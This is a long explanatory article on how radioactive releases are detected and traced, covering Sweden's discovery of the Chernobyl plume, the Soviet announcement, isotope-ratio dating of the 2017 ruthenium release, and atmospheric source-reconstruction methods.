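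A nuclear-powered satellite was a more remote possibility, but Sweden had already prepared twice for such satellites to re-enter. The isotopes could not easily rule one out, because a reactor in orbit also makes fission products. The trajectories could not easily do so either, because they show only where the air has been, not whether something fell into it from above. The height of the cloud was a better test, because a satellite that breaks up on re-entry leaves debris high in the atmosphere.

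On Monday afternoon, air force jets collected samples 300 metres above the Baltic, close to Soviet territorial waters, and scanned at altitudes up to 12 kilometres. The planes were kept ready to sample debris from nuclear tests, normally at around 10 kilometres, but had not flown for that purpose in the 1980s. That evening, FOA's scientists took a spectrometer up in a navy helicopter and found the cloud between 200 and 1,000 metres, with the highest concentration at about 700, which fitted a source on the ground. This evidence came after SSI had received the list of Soviet sites at 13:00. By then, FOA had ruled out a bomb and the Swedish reactors but had not yet tested the satellite hypothesis.

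There was also a false alarm that afternoon. Shortly after 17:00 a defence official on Gotland reported 150 microsieverts per hour, about a thousand times the normal level. If the figure was right, the islanders might need to take shelter. But the smallest reading the military instrument could show was about 100 microsieverts per hour, so somebody may have misread it. With the gamma station gone, there was no other local measurement to check it against. FOA's scientists flew there and measured 0.2 microsieverts per hour, about the same as in Stockholm.

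From this and the aircraft samples, they concluded that the plume had not hit Gotland particularly hard. This was probably also wrong. In a 1996 reconstruction, SMHI placed the centre of the cloud over the south of the island that Monday, beyond the end of the planes' route.

### The part that luck played

Sweden's instruments had been recording the plume for a full day before the alarm at Forsmark. The gate monitors had the advantage of being audible, and the plant's staff had strong reason to find out where the contamination came from. The weather also happened to help. The sociologist Rolf Lidskog recounts in the Kyiv Post that rain fell on parts of Sweden on 27 April while the wind was blowing from the south-east, and that it left contamination on the ground where people walked.

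Without Robinson's shoes and the alarm at Forsmark, Sweden might have lost some hours, or at worst a few days, but a cloud of that size could hardly have gone unnoticed for long. Staff at Studsvik had picked up similar contamination, and the Finnish military was coming to the same conclusion by midday. FOA already had the Stockholm filter in its laboratory, and by Finck's account the usual wait was only a few hours, so Vintersved would probably have measured it that afternoon anyway. However, FOA often combined several filters into a weekly sample, which could have delayed the result.

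A smaller release could have escaped notice. At 14:30 on Monday the filter at Umeå, in the north, was still clean, and the filters from outside Stockholm reached FOA by post. A weaker plume that crossed only a thinly monitored part of the country would have set off no gate alarm, and any trace of it on a filter might not have been examined for a week. Sweden later rebuilt the gamma network for this reason. SSI's *Tio år efter kärnkraftolyckan i Tjernobyl*, published for the tenth anniversary, counts 37 stations that report continuously and sound an alarm when the level rises above a set value.

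### Questions in Moscow and the announcement

After the Swedish government received FOA's list, its embassy in Moscow told Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the south-west of the Soviet Union, according to the Kyiv Post. The authorities denied it, and denied it again when the embassy raised it later that afternoon. Persson began to worry that he had miscalculated and caused a political crisis with a superpower.

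This account of the replies comes from an article published forty years later that centers on a meteorologist who was not in Moscow. It is not clear whether the Swedish diplomats met officials who denied an accident or officials who had no information and said so. Foreign journalists in Moscow got no answer. The Baron's *Memories of Chernobyl 40 years on* (2026), a recollection from the Reuters bureau, says the news from Sweden came in just before lunch. That must be too early, because at midday Moscow time staff at Forsmark still thought their own plant was the source.

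The Soviet news agency TASS issued its statement shortly after 19:00, or 21:00 in Moscow. In a few sentences, TASS reported that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged one of the reactors, that measures to deal with the consequences were under way, that the victims were receiving help, and that a government commission had been set up. The statement gave no date for the accident and no number of casualties, and it did not mention an evacuation or a cloud over other countries. In her report from Moscow that day, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, Christensen (1986) nevertheless called the statement unprecedented. Soviet authorities did not normally announce such accidents, and they had kept silent about the one at Kyshtym.

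### Whether Sweden forced the announcement

The European Parliament's article credits Forsmark with a "crucial role in forcing Soviet authorities to open up". *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* goes further, saying that Moscow gave in only after the Swedes had threatened to go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Swedes asked in the afternoon and TASS answered in the evening, which seems to support these claims, but testing them requires knowing when the Soviet leaders decided to publish.

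The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, discussed the accident that same Monday. The National Security Archive has a translated record, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986*. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, said, "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Several others agreed, and Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic. The members then resolved to prepare and publish a press announcement.

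The record does not give the hour of the meeting. It must have been after 09:00 Moscow time, because party secretary Vladimir Dolgikh reported radiation levels measured at that hour. That was 07:00 in Sweden, just before Robinson reached the monitor. FOA did not report its list of Soviet sites until 15:00 Moscow time, so Swedish diplomats can hardly have asked their question before then. If the Politburo met in the morning, it decided to publish before Sweden asked.

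The meeting was probably in the morning, since none of the participants mentioned Sweden. Their silence is fairly good evidence, though not conclusive. Dolgikh said that the radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres, and Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, added that it had reached Vilnius the day before. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington for over twenty years, argued that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. This would have been a strange thing to say if he had known that the cloud was already over Stockholm and that the Swedes were asking about it.

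The Politburo almost certainly first discussed the accident on Monday, 28 April. The record of that session comes from the Russian presidential archive, and a Russian text is also available from the Gorbachev Foundation's *Внеочередное заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС*. *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets* (Yaroshinskaya, 2011) dates the first discussion to 29 April, when the Politburo held a longer one. Yaroshinskaya was a Soviet parliamentary deputy who gained access to secret party files in 1991. If her date were right, TASS would have published its statement before the leadership had met, and foreign pressure would be a much more natural explanation for the statement.

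Swedish pressure may still have affected the timing. The resolution set no deadline, and the statement came out some hours after Swedish diplomats had begun to ask. Officials may have hurried because of the questions, or they may have needed the day to agree on a few cautious sentences. The denials Persson remembered fit either explanation, since the people who answered the embassy may not have known what the Politburo had decided. Salo, the IAEA's head of radiation protection, does not mention the supposed threat in *Information exchange after Chernobyl*, and recalls only that the first callers asked whether anyone had reported a reactor accident to the agency. Nobody had, and no treaty required it until states negotiated one later that year.

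Foreign detection did influence the decision in another way. Dobrynin's remark shows that at least one person at the table knew other countries were monitoring the air and therefore thought the secret could not be kept. Foreign monitoring was not the only consideration. Ryzhkov said that Saturday's reports had been fairly reassuring, and that the situation had turned out to be worse once senior officials flew to the site. The historian Kamil Dworaczek, in a Polish study of the Soviet silence between 26 and 28 April, objects to the common explanation that the Russians simply wanted to hide everything. Confusion may explain some of the delay. But Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, told the same meeting that the population was calm and that only a small circle of people knew.

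### What stayed hidden

That evening's statement left out much of what the Politburo had heard on Monday. Dolgikh had reported one person dead and another missing, 130 people with radiation poisoning, and the evacuation of all but 5,000 of the city's 45,000 inhabitants. The leaders met again at 10:30 on Tuesday. Vorotnikov, one of the leaders, recorded in *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* that Dolgikh now called the situation catastrophic and said the reactor was practically destroyed and the fuel was getting hotter.

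In another statement later that day, TASS admitted two deaths and an evacuation and called the radiation situation at the plant stable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. Outsiders had few ways to check this, and some of their guesses were no better. The same article repeats an unconfirmed report of more than 2,000 dead, far above anything the Politburo had heard. Foreign air samples could show that a great deal of radioactivity had escaped, but not how many casualties there were.

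Soviet officials revealed more on Tuesday, when they asked in Sweden and West Germany how to put out burning graphite, which surrounds the fuel in a Chernobyl-type reactor. A report reprinted in the Otago Daily Times' *1985* (the year should be 1986) says that experts inferred from one of these requests that the reactor had melted down and the fire was out of control. That same day, Soviet officials refused to give the Swedish ambassador any further information. Finnish ministries also asked for details in Helsinki and Moscow, with little success.

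Some decisions stayed secret for years. In 1992 the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* examined declassified files and found that about two weeks after the accident the government, with the Politburo's approval, had raised tenfold the amount of radiation it considered safe. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the aim was to reduce the number of people who would have to be examined and perhaps hospitalized. Foreign laboratories could not have discovered this change from air filters.

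Regular Soviet measurements began to reach other governments on 9 May. During a visit by the IAEA's director general, the Soviet authorities agreed to provide daily dose rates from seven stations, and the agency passed them on to the affected countries. Six were on the Soviet Union's western border and the seventh was 68 kilometres from the reactor.

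## What the mix of isotopes reveals about an accident

In April 1986 the Swedish scientists at FOA could rule out a bomb because their Stockholm filter contained caesium-134. The same kind of reasoning works for most releases, because each process that makes radioactive material produces a lot of some isotopes and very little of others. A laboratory that measures several isotopes on one filter can often work out what kind of process made them. Sometimes it can also date the process, as the American naval laboratory did with the Soviet bomb in 1949.

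### How the sources differ

Most artificial radionuclides form in one of two ways. Fission splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus into two lighter ones, called fission products, which include iodine-131, caesium-137 and ruthenium-106. Nuclei in ordinary materials such as steel can also absorb the neutrons that fission releases, forming radioactive activation products such as cobalt-60.

Caesium-134 hardly ever comes directly from fission. It forms when stable caesium-133 captures a neutron, and most caesium-133 comes from the decay of xenon-133, which has a half-life of five days. A bomb's neutrons are gone long before most of the xenon decays. In a reactor, caesium-133 is exposed to neutrons for years, so caesium-134 builds up. Its activity was about half that of caesium-137 in the Chernobyl plume and about equal to it in the Fukushima plume.

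A reactor that was running until the accident releases a lot of iodine-131 along with other isotopes. Spent fuel that has cooled for a year contains almost no iodine-131, but it still has caesium-137, strontium-90 and, for some years, ruthenium-106. Medical and industrial sources contain a single purified isotope, so a furnace that melts one releases that isotope and no other radioactive material.

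Routine maintenance can release a distinctive mix of isotopes. Cooling water slowly corrodes the steel in a reactor, and neutrons make the corroded metal radioactive. If some of it escapes when workers open the cooling circuit, a filter may collect manganese, iron and cobalt with little or no iodine or caesium.

| Source | Typical isotopes | Tell-tale ratio or absence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Barium-140, zirconium-95, iodine-131 and many others | Almost no caesium-134; ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 roughly 15 to 70 at first |
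| Running reactor | Iodine-131, caesium-134, caesium-137 and many others | Caesium-134 to caesium-137 about 0.5 to 1 |
| Spent fuel, cooled for a year | Caesium-134, caesium-137, strontium-90, ruthenium-106 | No iodine-131; ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 below 0.01 |
| Melted source | One isotope, such as caesium-137 or cobalt-60 | No other artificial isotopes |
| Reactor maintenance | Manganese-54, iron-59, cobalt-60 | Little or no iodine or caesium |

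An underground explosion may release only xenon, and analysts then have to compare its isotopes. A bomb makes a larger share of the short-lived ones, such as xenon-135 (half-life nine hours), whereas a reactor accumulates the longer-lived ones over months. The difference fades within days or weeks, so a late sample may not show whether the xenon came from a bomb or a reactor.

Real mixtures often fit the table less neatly. In June 2020, stations in Sweden, Norway and Finland measured slightly raised levels of radioactive isotopes, including caesium-134, caesium-137 and ruthenium-103, according to IRSN (2020), the French radiation protection institute. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of only 39 days, so the fuel must have been in a working reactor not long before. The IAEA concluded that the release probably came from a reactor in operation or under maintenance. World Nuclear News' *Source of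 low-level European release remains unknown* reports that the agency ruled out a mishandled radioactive source and thought a fuel-processing plant or a spent-fuel pool unlikely. The agency could not identify the reactor and depended on the country concerned to come forward.

### The decay clock

Two isotopes with different half-lives can serve as a clock. Let A and B be their activities in a sample, and let a and b be their decay constants. A decay constant is ln 2 divided by the half-life. Once production has stopped,

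A(t) = A(0) exp(−at) and B(t) = B(0) exp(−bt).

Dividing the first by the second gives the isotope ratio R:

R(t) = R(0) exp(−(a − b)t).

Solving for the time gives

t = ln(R(0)/R(t)) / (a − b).

The ratio between two isotopes does not depend on the total amount of material, so it does not matter how far the wind diluted the plume or how much air the pump drew in. The ratio is most reliable when both isotopes belong to the same element. They then behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so rain, filters and chimney scrubbers remove both in the same proportion. But the ratio between different elements, such as iodine and caesium, can change on the way to the monitor for reasons unrelated to decay.

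The mix of isotopes indicates how long ago neutrons stopped making them. At Chernobyl that was the moment of the accident, but spent fuel may have last taken part in a chain reaction years before anything escapes.

The ruthenium cloud of 2017 contained a suitable pair. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39.3 days and ruthenium-106 one of 371.8 days, so

a − b = 0.01764 − 0.00186 = 0.01577 per day,

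and the ratio halves about every 44 days. Masson and colleagues collected the measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. Ruthenium-106 emits no useful gamma rays itself, but it decays to rhodium-106, which has a half-life of 30 seconds and a clear gamma peak at 622 keV. Laboratories found it almost everywhere in Europe. Only about 15 locations also found ruthenium-103, at between 0.04 and 7.3 µBq per cubic metre. The average ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 was (2.7 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁴.

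The starting ratio depends on the reactor and the fuel. Masson and colleagues plot it for several types and arrive at an age of 530 to 590 days. Running the equation backwards from those ages gives starting ratios between about 1.2 and 3. With a value of 2,

t = ln(2 / 0.00027) / 0.01577 ≈ 565 days.

The paper rounds this to about two years, though it is closer to a year and a half. The release happened in late September 2017, so the fuel would have left the reactor core, or at least stopped producing power, between February and April 2016.

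That calculation is partly circular, because the starting ratio comes from the published ages. Fission data provide a rough independent check. Near the end of a fuel's life, about half the fissions are in uranium-235 and half in plutonium-239. On average, 5.0 per cent of them lead to ruthenium-103 and 2.4 per cent to ruthenium-106. The activity of each isotope rises to a maximum, where decay balances production. Ruthenium-103 reaches its maximum well within a year, while ruthenium-106 reaches 87 per cent of its maximum in three years. The starting ratio is therefore about 5.0 / (2.4 × 0.87), or 2.4, which gives an age of 576 days.

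Errors in either ratio change the estimated age only slightly. If the true starting ratio were twice as high, the fuel would be only 44 days older, and the uncertainty in the measured ratio shifts the age by less than four weeks. However, the estimate is valid only if all the ruthenium came from one batch. A little fresh fuel mixed with a lot of old fuel would give an age somewhere between the two.

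### Ruthenium almost alone

Before 2017, nobody had detected ruthenium-106 in the atmosphere since Chernobyl. Even Fukushima had not released enough to detect. In 2017, almost no other radioactive isotopes came with it. Several laboratories searched their filters for other gamma emitters and used chemical separation to look for strontium-90, plutonium, americium and curium, but found nothing unusual. In some tests, the activity of ruthenium was as much as 10,000 times that of any other isotope that might have been present.

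This rules out a reactor accident. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* notes that very hot fuel can give off ruthenium oxides if there is enough oxygen, but other fission products would have escaped too. A melted medical source doesn't explain the release either. Doctors treat eye tumours with ruthenium-106, but each applicator usually contains less than 10 million becquerels. Masson and colleagues put the release at about 250 terabecquerels (TBq, trillions of becquerels), so a furnace would have had to melt about 25 million applicators.

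Russian officials suggested that the release came from a satellite battery, but the isotopes also make that very unlikely. Ruthenium-106 loses half its power in about a year, so it is a poor fuel for a spacecraft. The ruthenium-103 also shows that the material had been in a reactor less than two years earlier.

Reprocessing plants, which recover uranium and plutonium from spent fuel, are a much better fit. They chop up the fuel and dissolve it in strong nitric acid. Most fission products stay in the acid, but some of the ruthenium turns into ruthenium tetroxide, which boils at 40 °C and passes into the exhaust gas, where the plant has to trap it. If the trapping failed, ruthenium could escape without the caesium, strontium and plutonium. Iodine and krypton also enter the exhaust gas, but the iodine-131 would have decayed after a year and a half, and krypton passes through a particle filter.

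Reprocessing plants have released ruthenium before. Windscale in England released about 0.37 TBq in 1973, and an explosion at Tomsk-7 in Siberia released about 0.52 TBq in 1993, along with other radionuclides. The 2017 release was several hundred times larger than either.

The chemists also tried to work out how far the reprocessing had progressed. Ruthenium tetroxide that escapes into the air should soon turn into ruthenium dioxide, which does not dissolve in water. But about half the ruthenium on the filters dissolved in water within ten minutes, and the rest had not dissolved after 24 hours. The ruthenium also behaved unlike bulk ruthenium dioxide when the chemists heated pieces of filter. It stayed on the filter up to 600 °C, and then almost all of it evaporated between 700 and 1,000 °C.

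Masson and colleagues concluded that the filters held at least two ruthenium compounds. The plant may already have treated the tetroxide to stabilise it, for example by trapping it in sodium hydroxide or hydrochloric acid, so the accident probably happened at an advanced stage of reprocessing. This conclusion is less certain than the case for reprocessing, because a few atoms of ruthenium dioxide scattered over dust may not behave like a lump of it. But a later analysis, cited in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020), supports the idea by identifying one of the compounds as a ruthenium chloride.

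Ordinary metals could have given another clue. *Chemical and radioanalytical investigations of 106Ru-containing air filters from Vienna* (Zok, Sterba and Steinhauser, 2018) compared filters from the episode with one from 2007. It covered 28 elements and found no anomalies, not even in the metals most closely related to ruthenium. If anything else melted or burned along with the ruthenium, it left too little to distinguish from the city's dust.

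### The cerium-144 hypothesis

The ruthenium was unusually pure, and it also came from unusually fresh spent fuel. Plants normally let spent fuel cool before reprocessing it because it is so radioactive at first, and the French plant at La Hague waits at least four years. An order for cerium-144 would have given a plant a reason to reprocess the fuel sooner.

Physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy were preparing an experiment called SOX to look for sterile neutrinos, a hypothetical fourth kind of neutrino. They planned to place a very strong radioactive source, containing at least 3.7 petabecquerels (3,700 TBq) of cerium-144, beside an existing detector, Borexino. The source had to be small enough to treat as a single point, so the cerium-144 had to be contained in about 2.5 kilograms of cerium, inside a capsule less than 15 centimetres across. The only potential supplier was Mayak,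 the site of the 1957 explosion.

The difficulty was that fission also makes stable cerium, which chemistry cannot separate from cerium-144. Only 30 to 43 grams of cerium-144 are required, but cerium-144 makes up less than 1 per cent of the cerium in the spent fuel that suppliers would ordinarily use. Its half-life is 285 days, so its activity falls by a factor of 2^(365/285), or about 2.4, each year, while the stable cerium remains. Cooling the fuel for two years instead of three would therefore make the cerium about 2.4 times as active per gram.

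The alternative was to take the fuel out of the reactor early. According to Masson and colleagues, this would gain 28 per cent if the fuel spent two years in the reactor instead of three, and 76 per cent if it spent only one. Even one year would barely have met the specification, so processing the fuel sooner may have looked like the only practical way. The size of the release is also plausible. The source would have required 700 to 1,000 kilograms of fuel, about two fuel assemblies, and the release corresponds to 7 to 10 per cent of the ruthenium-106 in them.

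Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the release. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, since the plant could have had other reasons to cancel. Nobody found cerium-144 from the release on a filter, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis because cerium is not volatile and would probably have stayed in the solution. Processing young fuel for another customer would have left the same trace in the air, and Masson and colleagues claim only that none of their findings refuted the hypothesis.

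### Stable isotopes on a Vienna filter

The argument from age depended on the assumption that the fuel had spent a normal lifetime in a power reactor. Lightly used fuel leaves the reactor with relatively more ruthenium-103, so it looks younger than it is. Producers of weapons plutonium use fuel only lightly because long irradiation builds up plutonium-240, which is undesirable in warheads. Mayak has a military history, so the ruthenium might have come from such fuel.

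Hopp and colleagues thought that lightly used fuel could have cooled for the customary three years. The decay equation rules this out if the ruthenium came from a single batch. For the activity ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 to be 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ after three years, it would have to have started at more than 8,000. The extreme case of light use, a brief burst of fission in uranium-235, gives a starting ratio of about 70 and an age of about 790 days, or two years and two months. The fuel was therefore young however lightly it had been used, but a military origin remained possible.

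To test that, Hopp and colleagues measured ruthenium's stable isotopes, whose proportions do not change with time. Natural ruthenium has seven. Fission produces plenty of ruthenium-101, -102 and -104 but hardly any of the lighter isotopes, because the decay chains that would lead to them stop or stall at molybdenum or technetium.

The chemists used five filters from a rooftop sampler in Vienna. One ran from 28 September to 4 October 2017, while the plume was passing. The other four, from 2015 to 2018, showed what the city's air normally contains, and one of them came from the day before the plume arrived. The chemists burned the filters to ash, dissolved the ash in acid and separated the ruthenium from molybdenum and palladium, which have isotopes of the same mass and would have distorted the result. This left between 0.4 and 3.4 nanograms of ruthenium per sample. A mass spectrometer then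 sorted the ruthenium atoms by mass and measured the proportion of each isotope.

The four reference filters contained natural ruthenium. The isotope ratios on the plume filter differed from natural ratios by tens of per cent, far more than any natural process could cause in such a heavy element. Between 65 and 90 per cent of the ruthenium on the plume filter came from nuclear fuel.

The proportions also depend on what fissioned. Plutonium-239 yields more of the heavier ruthenium isotopes than uranium-235 does. In fuel used to make weapons plutonium, nearly all the fissions are of uranium, but by the end of a power reactor's fuel cycle, more than half are of plutonium that has formed inside the fuel. The ruthenium on the Vienna filter matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and ruthenium from well-used power-reactor fuel. Among the common types, fuel from a VVER, the Russian design of pressurised-water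 reactor, matched best.

This makes a weapons origin unlikely and supports the normal starting ratio used to calculate the age of 565 days. It does not identify the plant, because several countries run VVERs. As evidence for Mayak, Hopp and colleagues cite the small number of reprocessing plants and Mayak's regular handling of fuel from one model, the VVER-440. They also mention a train that brought naval fuel to Mayak six weeks before the release, on a route past the Kola power station and its four VVER-440 reactors, but they have no evidence that it carried the fuel involved in the release. The result is based on a single filter from the plume, and the comparison left out rarer designs such as heavy-water and research reactors.

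### Traces with several possible sources

Investigators can learn much less from a single isotope, such as the caesium-137 released when a steelworks near Algeciras, Spain, melted a radioactive source at the end of May 1998. The source contained an estimated 0.3 to 3 TBq, at most about a hundredth of the activity in the 2017 release. Foreigners reputedly noticed the accident first. Masson and colleagues confirm the foreign detections but do not say who raised the alarm.

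The absence of caesium-134 would have been evidence against a fresh reactor accident in 1998, but it could not have shown whether the caesium-137 came from the steelworks or from old fallout. Twelve years after Chernobyl, the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 in its fallout had dropped from about 0.5 to 0.01, so a weak sample of Chernobyl dust would also have looked like pure caesium-137. Caesium-137 alone also does not show when it was released. To find the steelworks, investigators needed either to know how much caesium was in the air, where and when, or to receive a report from the plant.

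Iodine-131 has the opposite drawback, since it shows that something happened recently but not what it was. In early 2018 Finland's STUK measured 0.7 to 1.6 µBq of iodine-131 per cubic metre at Kotka and then at Kajaani, and The Barents Observer (2018) reported that the source was unknown. Isokivi (2026) reported in *STUK: Kahden suomalaiskaupungin ilmassa radioaktiivista jodia* that STUK found iodine-131 again in autumn 2026, at Kotka and Imatra near the Russian border.

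rp.pl's *W Finlandii wykryto substancje radioaktywne. Jest komunikat* (2026) identifies the metals that STUK found in January 2026 as manganese-54, iron-59, cobalt-60 and niobium-95, and lists all four at Imatra. The first three are activation products of steel. Niobium-95 forms in fuel and in the zirconium tubes around it. Because the mixture contains no iodine or caesium, it looks like dust from a reactor's cooling circuit, which agrees with STUK's suggestion of maintenance work. Iron-59 has a half-life of 44.5 days, and less than half a per cent of it survives a year, so the metal had probably been near a running reactor core within the previous few months.

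A more exact date would require the starting ratios, which depend on the composition of the steel and how long it had been in the reactor. Fission fixes the starting ratio for ruthenium within fairly narrow limits, but there is no standard starting ratio for steel. The isotopes also don't show which country's reactor released them. STUK probably needed information from the Finnish plants themselves to rule them out, since their steel produces the same isotopes. Jacobsen, who covered the detection for Reuters, noted that Sweden and Russia also have reactors in the region.

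No one appears to have identified a source since. Russia's official monitoring bulletin for that month, НПО «Тайфун»'s *Бюллетень о радиационной обстановке на территории России в январе 2026 г* (2026), reports no abnormal isotopes in routine air samples from the European part of the country. This is weak evidence against a Russian source, because a routine check can easily miss a few microbecquerels and a narrow plume may not have passed over any of the stations. The bulletin does record iodine-131 eight times that January at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. The highest value was 1,900 µBq per cubic metre, more than a thousand times the Finnish readings of 2018 but far below the Russian safety limit.

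## How weather records lead back to the source

The isotopes on a filter can show what kind of plant released them, but rarely which plant. Analysts use wind and rain records to find the location. A back-trajectory traces one parcel of air backwards from a detector. Inverse modelling simulates releases from many places and times to find the source term (how much of which isotopes escaped, where, when and at what height) whose plume best matches the measurements.

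### Back-trajectories

Weather services combine observations from balloons, satellites and ground stations with a forecasting model, which gives them an estimate of the wind at every point of a three-dimensional grid. A trajectory program starts at the detector at the time of the sample, looks up the wind there and moves the parcel a short step against it:

earlier position = current position − wind velocity × time step.

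The calculation then repeats the step using the wind at the new position, until it has traced the air back several days. In a wind of 10 metres per second, air travels about 860 kilometres a day.

*Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* applies this method to the ruthenium cloud of 2017. The calculation runs backwards from a point in Hungary at noon on 4 October to the start of 27 September. If the ruthenium escaped at ground level, the most probable source region lies between the Volga and the Urals, an area several hundred kilometres wide.

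A trajectory passes over many places, and the wind data don't show where along the path the air picked up the radioactivity. FOA's trajectories in 1986 left five Soviet sites on its list for this reason. Errors also grow with distance. Over 3,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Hungary to the southern Urals, a constant five-degree error in wind direction would put the path off by about 260 kilometres.

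Long sampling periods make the problem worse because a filter that runs for a week collects air that arrived along many paths. In October and November 2011, stations in several European countries found iodine-131 on filters that had run for several days. Trajectories narrowed the source down only to central Europe, according to *Numerical simulations of atmospheric dispersion of iodine-131 by different models*. The Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority identified the source on 17 November, when it reported that iodine had been escaping in Hungary, probably because of a faulty filtration system.

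Air also mixes as it travels, so no parcel stays intact for a week. Modellers therefore often simulate many particles, which move with the wind and make small random movements to represent turbulence. When the program runs backwards, the particles spread out from the detector into a cloud. The cloud covers all the places from which a release could have reached the sample, and its density at each place shows how strongly a release there would have affected the sample. Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues (2025), in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, used ten million particles for each measurement.

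### Inverse modelling

Inverse modelling uses all the measurements together. Saunier, Quélo and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of a reconstructed source term to meteorological data and deposition scheme*, write the problem as

measurements = transport matrix × release rates + error, or μ = Hσ + ε.

The vector μ lists the measurements, and σ lists the amounts that a candidate site released in each time interval. Each entry in the matrix H is the reading that one unit of material released in a particular interval would cause in a particular sample. The term ε covers errors in the instruments and in the transport model.

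The equation is linear because doubling the release doubles the concentration everywhere. Most of the computing therefore goes into filling in the matrix, which only has to be done once. The transport model can run forwards from every possible release or backwards from every measurement, whichever takes fewer runs.

For each candidate site, the program then looks for the release that makes the squared differences between simulation and measurement as small as possible:

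J(σ) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ − (Hσ)ᵢ)².

It begins with a guess at the amounts released, adjusts them step by step to reduce J, and stops when it can reduce J no further. It does not allow negative releases. Once it has done this for every site, the analysts compare how well the sites fit.

### Two sites and three stations

Suppose that only two plants, A and B, could have caused a release, and that three stations took samples. The table shows how many millibecquerels (mBq) per cubic metre each station would record for every terabecquerel a plant released.

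| Station | Per TBq from A | Per TBq from B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.06 | nothing |

With only stations 1 and 2, the best-fitting release from A is

(0.10 × 21 + 0.05 × 9) / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 204 TBq.

The same formula gives 255 TBq for B. Either release would produce 20.4 mBq at station 1 and 10.2 mBq at station 2, so the squared differences add up to 1.8 in each case, and analysts cannot tell from the two detections which plant was the source.

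Station 3 detected nothing, which settles the choice in favor of A. A release of 255 TBq from B would have produced 15.3 mBq there. If the fit counts the non-detection as zero, the best-fitting release from B falls to 176 TBq. That release would produce 14.1, 7.0 and 10.6 mBq at the three stations, and the squared differences from the measurements add up to 163. The total for A is still 1.8.

The example also shows why many fits need a penalty. Suppose that station 3 was out of order and both plants might have released something. Then 100 TBq from A and 130 TBq from B would fit exactly as well as 204 TBq from A alone, and so would countless other combinations. The same difficulty arises with a single plant if releases on different days would have reached the stations in similar proportions. Modellers can add a term such as

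½ λ Σⱼ (σⱼ − bⱼ)²,

where b is a first guess at the release and λ sets how heavily to penalise departures from it. This gives a single answer, but part of it comes from the guess. With a guess of zero and a very small λ, the fit would assign 124 TBq to A and 100 TBq to B, although nothing in the measurements supports that split.

Bayesian methods instead start with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible source before seeing the measurements. Van Leuven and colleagues gave equal prior probability to every location in a box from 40 to 80 degrees east and 45 to 70 degrees north. Their method also uses each instrument's detection limit, because a non-detection shows only that the concentration was below that limit.

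### Where the errors come from

*Approach to Localization of Atmospheric Release* (2019) notes that the measurements, the transport model, the weather data and the fitting technique all add uncertainty. Rain is a particular problem because a shower can be much smaller than a grid cell. Suppose rain between plant B and station 3 removed 95 per cent of the particles, but the weather data missed it. A release of 255 TBq from B would then have produced less than 1 mBq at station 3, so the clean filter there would be very weak evidence against B being the source.

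Rain also affects some elements more than others. Persson, Rodhe and De Geer (1986) found in *The Chernobyl accident* that rain brought down most of the Chernobyl caesium in Sweden in 1986, while much of the zirconium-95 settled without rain.

Long sampling periods weaken a fit, just as they blur a trajectory. Western, Millington and colleagues (2020), in *Source estimation of an unexpected release of Ruthenium-106 in 2017*, left out three Russian samples that had run for more than three months. They also left out all measurements below the detection limit, which reduced the 1,069 available air measurements to 473. Leaving out such measurements would have removed station 3 from the example above.

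### The search for the 2017 source

The French institute IRSN began looking for the source of the ruthenium while stations were still reporting it. Saunier, Didier and colleagues (2019) published the result in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*. They compared air measurements with simulations from ldX, the institute's long-range dispersion model.

The follow-up by Saunier and colleagues describes a search of this kind, which used more than 1,000 air measurements and 336 candidate points, spaced two degrees apart between 26 and 66 degrees east and 35 and 65 degrees north. For each point, the program estimated 21 daily releases between 22 September and 13 October. The fit needed no penalty term because there were far more measurements than unknowns. Slides by Saunier (2021) show a wider area with 720 points, starting at 6 degrees west.

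The 2019 search pointed to the southern Urals. Among the nuclear plants there, a release from Mayak agreed best with the measurements. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* estimates that about 250 TBq was released, most of it on 26 September, and that the release may have begun on 23 September. For 72 per cent of the measurements, the simulated concentration was within a factor of five of the observed one.

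A factor of five is a loose standard for any one station, since a simulated value from 2 to 50 mBq would match a measurement of 10 mBq. But the measurements ranged from a few microbecquerels to more than 170 mBq, a factor of tens of thousands, so matching most of them this closely is a good result. It is not an independent test, however, because the release amounts had been fitted to the same measurements. The comparison between candidate sites is more informative. In the follow-up, simulated releases from sites in the southern Urals matched more than 40 per cent of the measurements within a factor of two, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for a wide area reaching from the northern Urals into western Russia. A source in Europe outside Russia looked very unlikely.

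Ruthenium on the ground is a better check because the fit did not use it. The 2019 paper reports that simulated and observed deposition agree, but the follow-up reports that the earlier simulation strongly underestimated deposition in Scandinavia and overestimated it in Hungary. Van Leuven and colleagues tried to locate the source from deposition alone, using 30 measurements made more than 1,000 kilometres from Mayak. They found this feasible, though tests with artificial data showed that air measurements would locate a source more precisely.

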